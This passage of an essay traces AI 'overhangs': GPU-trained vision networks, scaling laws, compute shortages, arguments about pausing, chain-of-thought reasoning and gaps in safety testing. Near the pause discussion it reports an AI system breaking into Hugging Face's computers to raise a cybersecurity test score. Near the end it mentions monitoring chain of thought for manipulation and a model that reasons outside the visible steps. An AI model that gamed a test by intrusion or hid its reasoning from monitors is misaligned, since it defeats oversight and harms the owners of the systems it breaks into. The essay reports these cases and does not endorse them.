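| Date | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ready date | 1989 | LeCun's convolutional networks read handwritten digits |
| Cost-change date | about 2009 | Fast, programmable cards and ImageNet were both available |
| Recognition date | 2009 or 2010 | Stanford and Swiss groups invested work in large networks on graphics chips |
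| General use | about 2014 | Most computer vision researchers had switched |

The ready date is generous, because nobody had shown in 1989 that the method would work on photographs. The cost-change date is also uncertain, but it can't be much earlier than 2007. At the speeds Steinkraus and colleagues reported, their card would have needed about 100 days to train the digit reader that Cireşan's group trained in 114.5 hours. Krizhevsky needed many training runs for AlexNet, which had 630 million connections between neurons, and at the same speed a single run would have taken about nine years, even if the network had fitted in the card's memory.

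Some people saw that graphics chips suited neural networks before the gain was large enough to matter. Microsoft's patent application on the idea, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, dates back to December 2003, so by the strict test the recognition lag was a year or less. Most vision researchers didn't notice until late 2012, about three years after the cost-change date, or five years counting from CUDA. Even five years is less than a quarter of the 23 years between LeCun's first convolutional networks and AlexNet. For most of the remaining time, the method could not have worked on photographs, however much attention it received, because computers were too slow and labelled pictures too scarce.

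## Training ever larger language models, 2017 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found a network design that suited graphics chips, and then a formula for how much a model would improve if they used more computation to train it. Several large companies could have paid for much bigger models than anyone had built, but few tried. In July 2020 the researcher Andy Jones called this an overhang and forecast that companies would close it within months, but they took more than three years.

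### The transformer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. During training, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The text already contains the right answers, so people don't have to label it as they did the photographs for AlexNet.

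Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which go through a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Each step depends on the one before, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. That year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which does not use a running summary. For each token, a transformer language model scores how relevant every earlier token is, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in those proportions. In "the dog that chased the cats", the next verb should be singular because of "dog", so a trained model should give "dog" a large share even though "cats" is nearer.

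During training, the whole text is already available, so a chip can process all the tokens at once with a few large matrix multiplications. But each token must be compared with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen describes the transformer's advantage as mostly efficiency. Gwern thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense. If so, the transformer mainly lowered the cost of something already possible.

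### A formula for getting better

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported training many transformers of different sizes and finding that prediction errors fell along smooth curves as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the training compute, as long as the other two did not run short. They called these relationships scaling laws.

They measured error by the loss. If a model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the model's overall loss is the average over a long text. A model with loss *L* is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among *e*^*L* equally likely tokens. The curve for compute that OpenAI published with its model GPT-3 is

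*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

| Training compute, relative to GPT-3 | Predicted loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

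Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent. The gain looks small for so much compute, but it was predictable, which was new. A company could train small models cheaply, plot the curve and estimate how well a large model would perform before paying to train it.

The formula cannot hold for ever, because no reader can predict every word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than three times what GPT-3 used, though their estimate was vague. The formula also predicts only the loss, not what a model with that loss can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in the user's request, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern knew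 of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that this ability would appear at that size.

### Jones's forecast

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Jones feared that companies could already build far more powerful AI and had not realised it. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Given these budgets, he thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo's self-driving cars, which were much further from reaching the market. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times its size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

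Jones considered possible obstacles to building larger models. He thought there was enough text to train a model 1,000 times larger, which would need about 10 trillion tokens, because the world's 130 million books alone held more words than that. He also thought the model would be cheap enough to run, at about $2 per page of writing.

Jones was less sure about hardware. Training GPT-3 had taken the equivalent of about 500 chips running for a year, roughly 1 percent of the number Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. One project 100 times as large would therefore have needed a whole quarter's sales, and several at once would have exhausted the supply. Connecting half a million chips was also a different problem from connecting 500, and he acknowledged that testing ways to do it might take more than a few months.

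### What happened

Nine months later, after a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything near 100 times GPT-3's compute, Jones called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a run 10 times as large as GPT-3's within 18 months, but thought a run 100 times as large was very unlikely in that period. He said he had wrongly assumed that other people were about as impressed by GPT-3 as he was. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was harder than he had expected.

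The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute behind notable models. By its figures, the larger runs arrived as follows:

| Model | Announced | Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | about 8 | 21 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 65 | 32 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | about 160 | 41 |

OpenAI and Google never published the compute for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so those two figures could be far off. OpenAI also finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Even so, the first known training run to use more than 10 times GPT-3's compute came about two years after the post, and the first to use more than 100 times came more than three years after.

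Jones was right that the method would keep working. GPT-4 used more than 20 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formula to fail, and OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs. But in 2022 DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, corrected one part of the scaling laws, finding that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Its model Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model but performed better, with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much training text.

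The largest training runs grew more slowly than Jones predicted. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, they grew about fourfold a year, which is very fast but not a jump. In the invented example at the start, use could leap because people could buy any amount of the cheap ingredient. But a company that came to believe in large models still had to order chips, wire them together and learn to keep a run going for months.

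### Why Google and DeepMind held back

Google had invented the transformer and had more computing power than OpenAI. GPT-3 needed only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. In 2020, this raised the obvious question of whether Google had already trained a larger model in secret.

Gwern thought it had not, because its researchers did not believe in what Gwern called the scaling hypothesis, the idea that once researchers have a design that works at any size, more intelligent behaviour will emerge simply from training larger networks on more varied data. Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, was too practical to speculate on something so expensive and preferred work it could put into products such as Google Translate. DeepMind was ambitious enough, but it expected to reproduce the abilities of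 a brain one module at a time, with researchers inventing and tuning each part. It also had secure funding and plenty of talent, so it saw no need to hurry. OpenAI had neither and could not hope to beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it did what start-ups do and bet on an idea its rivals dismissed.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, gave a similar account of neural networks in general. He said that the ideas already existed, and that conviction was what was missing once data and computing power were also available.

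The doubters had some good reasons. Gwern had also expected the gains to tail off before 100 billion weights. Readers of Jones's post pointed out that Google already used a smaller language model in its search engine, and that GPT-3 might not be accurate enough to justify its higher cost. One asked whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right. The reply was that a 70 percent chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology was easily worth a billion dollars. That is correct if the chance really was 70 percent, but nobody at the time had a good way to estimate it.

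Gwern also underestimated how much Google would change. In 2019 Google Brain took about half a year to train a model eight times the size of GPT-2, and its researchers concluded that size was a key part of progress. By 2022 Gwern judged that DeepMind had moved enormously towards scaling fairly soon after GPT-3, and that Google Brain had done the same, perhaps more slowly. *The Scaling Hypothesis* was also wrong to predict that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race.

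The recognition lag was therefore short. A large company could afford a model like GPT-3 by about 2018, when both the transformer and enough chips were available, although nobody could know then that it would be worth the money. The lag was about a year if Google's 2019 model counts as a commitment by a second group. It was nearly three years if recognition means a commitment to models larger than GPT-3, because DeepMind trained one with 280 billion weights in late 2020. Either way, Jones wrote his post near the end of the period in which most experts overlooked the method, and much of the wait that followed was adoption lag.

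### An expense paid once

Before GPT-3, researchers usually trained or adjusted a separate model for each task, so spending $5 million on one model looked extravagant. The expense was easier to justify once the same model could translate, summarise and answer questions, because developers pay for training once and running the model is cheap. Jones estimated that GPT-3 would produce about 500 pages for $1 of computing.

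| Pages written in total | Training cost per page | Running cost per page | Total per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5.00 | $0.002 | $5.002 |
| 100 million | $0.05 | $0.002 | $0.052 |
| 10 billion | $0.0005 | $0.002 | $0.0025 |

A large general model is wasteful for an organisation that needs it for only one narrow purpose. But when a company has hundreds of millions of customers, the training cost is spread over so much use that it adds very little to the cost of each page the model produces.

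Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because backpropagation needs another four, and it has to process the whole training text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the operations used to train it would be enough to run it on about 900 billion, or over a billion pages. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number is lower.

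By the same arithmetic, a developer can run many copies of a finished model. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that GPT-4 had needed about 10,000 chips for training but only about 8 to run, in which case the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The gap widens as models grow. A model three times as large needs about three times as much training text, so training it takes nine times as much compute, but running it takes only three times as much. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the essay, replied on the AI Impacts blog that one training run can take the world from nobody having an ability to anyone with the model's weights being able to use it on a large scale.

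### From surplus to shortage

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most of what AI needed to expand rapidly already existed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), by the software engineer Steve Newman, lists what was in place. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to chips designed for AI. Huge quantities of text were already digital. Most office work had moved from paper to computers, where an AI could do it. Newman compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

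Newman says the world's AI computing power has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. He also says it doubles every seven months, which would give only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. Either growth was faster in the earlier years or the larger figure is too high.

Demand grew even faster. An AI agent can work on a long task by itself for hours after a single request, and a software engineer running many agents at once can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Training had once been the main expense, but at this rate of use the cost of running the models mattered too, and models that reason at length before answering added to it.

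By the spring of 2026, demand for computing power exceeded supply. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was tightening its usage limits and having frequent outages. The rental price of Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chip, which had been falling, began to rise steeply. An analyst whom Newman cites expected AI to take most of the world's computer memory production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027, and the shortage was already making laptops and phones more expensive. Only months earlier, people had worried that leading AI companies had bought far too much computing power. The journalist Reed Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that the companies now feared they had bought too little.

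Elon Musk's company xAI had built one of the world's largest data centres in record time, but could not make full use of it and was handing it over to Anthropic. This surplus was small and did not last, because everybody in the industry knew what the chips were worth.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some people argue against pausing AI development because a pause could create an overhang. If training stops while chip makers carry on, they say, unused computing power will accumulate and progress will be sudden when training resumes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought the safest course was for human-level AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival made slow improvement more likely, he wrote, "due to less of a compute overhang", and slow improvement would give people time to solve safety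 problems as they appeared. He was using Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument as a reason to develop AI sooner.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies the same reasoning to regulation, arguing that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the overhang. It also claims that a month of preparation is more useful once powerful AI is close, because researchers then have better models to study. If both claims are true, a pause gives researchers more time early on but less time when powerful AI is close and preparation is more useful.

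In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman worked out when a government cap on the size of training runs would lead to unusually fast progress afterwards. This would happen only if the cap ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if they could also catch up to where they would have been without it.

How much that matters depends on how far developers catch up. Suppose training runs grow fourfold a year, as they did from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, until a cap holds them at one size for two years. If developers then catch up completely, the first run after the cap is 16 times as large as the last one before it. If they only resume the old rate of growth, there is no jump, and they stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman expected a result between these two but did not know where it would fall. He asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the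 same compute in 2018. Developers learn from each run how to do the next one, and they fund it partly with income from the last model, so a pause deprives them of experience and income as well as time.

He also thought governments could reduce the danger by planning how a cap would end. A cap that expires on a fixed date, or that a court strikes down, might release a large surplus all at once, but one that rises a little each year never does.

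*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) objects that a pause would also slow the growth of the surplus. If the largest customers stop training bigger models, chip makers have less reason to build factories and design faster chips, investors fund less research, and fewer people enter the field. An overhang would then be harmful only if developers used it up in months rather than years, and the essay expresses doubt that they could.

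A reader replied that during a three-year pause, Nvidia might release three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to spend might double every year, for a factor of 8. Together these would make the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times as large, in effect, as the last one before it.

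That number is much too high. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of gaming cards roughly every two years, so three years would bring one and a half generations and a factor of 8. If algorithms kept pace with hardware, as the reader assumed, the total would be 8 × 8 × 8, or about 500. The calculation also depends on spending and chip design continuing as if there were no pause, which the essay disputes.

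The objection is strongest against a pause in all AI work and weaker against a limit on only the largest training runs, which governments are more likely to adopt. Under such a limit, companies would still want chips to run the models they already had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power, so demand from everyone else would keep chip factories busy.

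But in a shortage like that of 2026, the chips freed by a pause would go to paying customers. A developer could take them back for training when the pause ended, but would lose the income from those customers. Hanson had made the same point to Shulman in 2008 about emulated engineers. Chips already in use can still contribute to a jump, but they make it more expensive than idle chips would.

The history of other technologies gives little support to the argument. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for technologies that leapt forward after a pause because their ingredients had kept improving, and found none. This is weak evidence, because few technologies have stopped for reasons unrelated to their merits. Experience since GPT-3 also gives the argument little support. In 2020, companies had the money for a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's,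 but they needed until late 2023 to carry one out, although they were not trying very hard for part of that time.

Altman had changed his emphasis by July 2026. An AI system had broken into Hugging Face's computers to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused its model training in response. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman then said that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

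### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

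The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. In Stein-Perlman's terms, developers catch up almost completely, recovering all but 2 or 3 of the 42 lost days. They can do this without a stock of idle chips because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods.

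Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more if the company continues it, because it delays the research itself and does so again with every new model. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

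## Letting language models reason at length, 2020 to 2026

A developer can improve a language model's answers by training a bigger model, or by letting the existing one write more before it answers. The second method uses inference compute instead of training compute. There was a capability overhang from 2020, when GPT-3 could already benefit from this method, until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first prominent model trained to reason at length. Few researchers knew before 2022 that GPT-3 could benefit.

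### Why written steps help

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a language model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. A series of written steps like these is called a chain of thought.

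A transformer sends each token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A model that answers at once must therefore do both the subtraction and the addition within that fixed amount of computation. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", it can use the 3 from the text when it does the addition. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* compares this to using scratch paper.

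Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* uses a simple formula to explain why writing out the steps helps. If a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets them all right with probability *P*^*n*. For five steps, that is 59 percent if *P* is 0.9 and 95 percent if *P* is 0.99. Writing the steps out raises *P* by turning one hard task into several easier ones. Gwern suggests that models did not do this unprompted because the text they learn to imitate rarely shows all the working.

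Another possible explanation is that extra tokens give the model more time to compute. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots, the same length as the equation they needed, before answering. The dots did not help, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights also gained nothing from the technique because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical, so nobody could have discovered it by experimenting with GPT-2.

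### From a text game to a research paper

In July 2020, hobbyists discovered that GPT-3 did much better at multiplication when they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. It failed most problems when they asked for the answer directly. Some of them had early access to GPT-3, and others reached it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a "Dragon" setting that ran on the model. Their results showed that a model that fails with one prompt might still succeed with another. Gwern had already complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that bad prompts were holding down GPT-3's test scores.

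Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, with one copy picking out the next number and another keeping the running total. Its author almost quit several times, and GPT-3 still made mistakes with large sums. One reader tried similar prompts and got much worse results. Another warned that people would tend to share the examples that hid how much of the work the human was doing.

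Since at least 2017, before GPT-3, some academics had trained models on solutions with written steps, which are expensive to collect. The players had found that a large enough model needed no such training. Wei and colleagues published their paper in January 2022, 20 months after the GPT-3 paper, and used eight worked examples in the prompt. That May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were unnecessary too. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue.

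The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two collections of arithmetic word problems. GSM8K is the harder one.

| Model | Test | Prompt | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 version) | MultiArith | One added sentence | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3 (2022 version) | GSM8K | One added sentence | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| PaLM | GSM8K | One added sentence | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| PaLM | GSM8K | Eight examples | 17.9 | 56.9 |

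Some of the other gains came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 scored 12.7 percent without the added sentence and 54.8 percent with it, but it scored 54.3 percent without any steps when the request for the answer was reworded. The arithmetic gains remained with the new wording, which raised GPT-3's score without steps on MultiArith to only 22.7 percent. Steps made GPT-3 slightly worse at multiple-choice questions about common sense.

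By September 2024 the best models did so well on GSM8K that OpenAI no longer found it useful for comparing them. *LongCoT*, a newer benchmark, has 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and chess. These problems take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve.

The ready date for written steps is July 2020. The cost-change date is about the same, because GPT-3 already cost only about a fifth of a cent per page to run, by Jones's estimate. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, rediscovered the technique before academic groups, and papers describing it under the name "scratchpads" appeared in 2021. The recognition lag was therefore probably about a year. The players had been publishing their results all along, but on game and hobbyist forums that few academics read.

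### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length without a special prompt. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer against the correct one, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes o1 as "let's think step by step" applied in both training and use.

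OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 percent. It reached 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Each doubling of the computation o1 used while thinking also raised its accuracy by a roughly similar amount.

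OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with an existing language model and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added these stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also describes:

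1. Train the original model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Have the model write many solutions, keep the best, and train on those together with other kinds of text, about 800,000 samples in all.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding answers that people would find helpful and harmless.

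R1-Zero shows that a developer did not need people to write out long solutions for the model to copy. No one knows whether the same method would have worked on GPT-3 in 2020. A model learns from this kind of reward only if some of its attempts succeed, and weaker models succeed less often.

### How a long answer became worth buying

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, and each token takes time to produce, so someone who wanted only a number had good reason to see a page of working as waste. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a chain of thought made an answer up to ten times as expensive.

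Suppose a direct answer costs 1 cent and a reasoned one costs 10. If the answers are as accurate as PaLM's on GSM8K, the extra 9 cents raises the chance of a correct answer by 39 percentage points. The reasoning is then worth buying if a correct answer is worth more than 9 ÷ 0.39, or about 23 cents. That threshold is lower if a wrong answer does damage. Reasoning would not be worth buying for a pub quiz, but it would be well worth it for a repair to a company's payroll software.

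This cost inversion differs from the ones in factories and error-correcting codes because it did not depend on a fall in price. GPT-3's tokens were already cheap in 2020, but people did not know that generating more of them could improve accuracy. Reinforcement learning then made long reasoning more useful. *o1* (2024) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said on the day the company released o1 that it wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

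Using more compute when a model runs can also replace compute in training. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs and selects a few to submit. A version with 300 million weights and a million candidates per problem beat one with 9 billion weights and 1,000 candidates, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The best balance depends on how many answers people want. A laboratory with one important problem can use a smaller model and run it for longer, while a company that answers billions of questions may do better with a larger one.

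### Gains measured in training compute

Prompts, tools and extra training improve scores on different tests, so it is hard to say which improvement is larger. Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation goes like this:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute *C* performs without the technique.
2. Measure how well it performs with the technique.
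3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute. Tool use therefore helped on those questions as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. It brought little or no improvement on translation, even though the model could use a translation program.

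| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Learning to use tools | over 20 on some tests, 1 on others | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

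Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. The extra training usually took less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. But these figures have serious weaknesses. The team ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers by the techniques' inventors, who may have chosen tests on which the techniques did well. A gain can also be very large because extra training compute does little for a task, which makes any other improvement look enormous by comparison. One of the team's estimates was 1.2 million, and they thought some of their figures were implausibly high.

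Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match the reasoning model o1 on three tests of mathematics and science. At the rate training compute grew from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

Progress also sped up around this time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Reasoning models probably contributed, but they can't easily explain the first few months of the faster progress, because OpenAI did not release o1 until September.

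### Whether the ability was already there

Reasoning models closed an overhang to the extent that reinforcement learning got them to use abilities they already had, rather than teaching them new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

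The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose the original model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, A and B. Training raises its chance on A to 90 percent but eliminates the approach that occasionally solved B.

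| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Similarly, in one of their training runs, the model's score with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read an original model's solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K problems that it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

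Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, had a different effect. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its original version no matter how many attempts both were given. The training gave it abilities that the original model did not show even with many more attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities if developers use it differently. Its method first finds problems that the model can barely solve, or can't solve, in many attempts. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the new ways of reasoning. Models from three families improved, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can add ability. But the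 new reasoning may have come from the teacher, as it does in distillation, so the result is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found about reinforcement learning alone.

Their experiments also used fairly small models and modest training runs, and did not settle whether much more training would change the result. The question is less clear for long tasks. By Gwern's formula, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right would complete a 200-step argument without error about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99 percent, it would succeed about once in seven or eight. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, an ability that appears once in a billion attempts is useless, and training that raises it to one in eight produces something valuable, whether or not the ability counts as new.

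An ability that appears once in 100 attempts is useful only if there is a way to recognise the correct answer. A computer can test a program quickly, so the original models' rare successes in programming were an overhang. A person asking for medical advice has no such test and would have to choose among 100 conflicting answers.

### One prompt for each problem

By 2026 reasoning models could do original mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one shot. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

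OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, which the Xena Project discusses in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems. That success rate would be too low for a mathematician who spends months on each problem, so mathematicians choose their problems carefully. When an attempt takes one prompt, it makes sense to try thousands of problems, including many that look unpromising. Some of the solved problems may have been ones that any good mathematician could have solved given the time. The 9 percent is a lower bound on what the model could do, because OpenAI made little effort to find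 the best prompt for each problem.

### What safety tests can miss

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The history of GPT-3 suggests that such tests can miss abilities. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak points out that researchers published the technique more than a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, and he doubts that anyone can reliably measure a model's capabilities before release. The players discovered the technique sooner, but the problem remains because they too found it only after OpenAI had given them access.

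Testers can reduce the risk by giving a model tools, extra training and many attempts, which will reveal more of what it can do than asking each question once. They still can't try techniques that nobody has invented. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because a gain of five and a gain of 20 would call for very different margins, and they did not know how large a gain several techniques could produce together.

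In *The Three AI Pills*, from August 2026, Mowshowitz expects people to get much better at using existing models even if developers never build more capable ones. The consequences of these improvements depend on how a developer releases a model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can add restrictions when somebody discovers a dangerous use. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and apply later techniques to it, often for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

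Written reasoning has a safety advantage because people can read it. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating users, provided that the text faithfully reflected how the model reached its answers. Newer designs may make such monitoring harder. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model can do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

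## Proving software correct, 2009 to 2026

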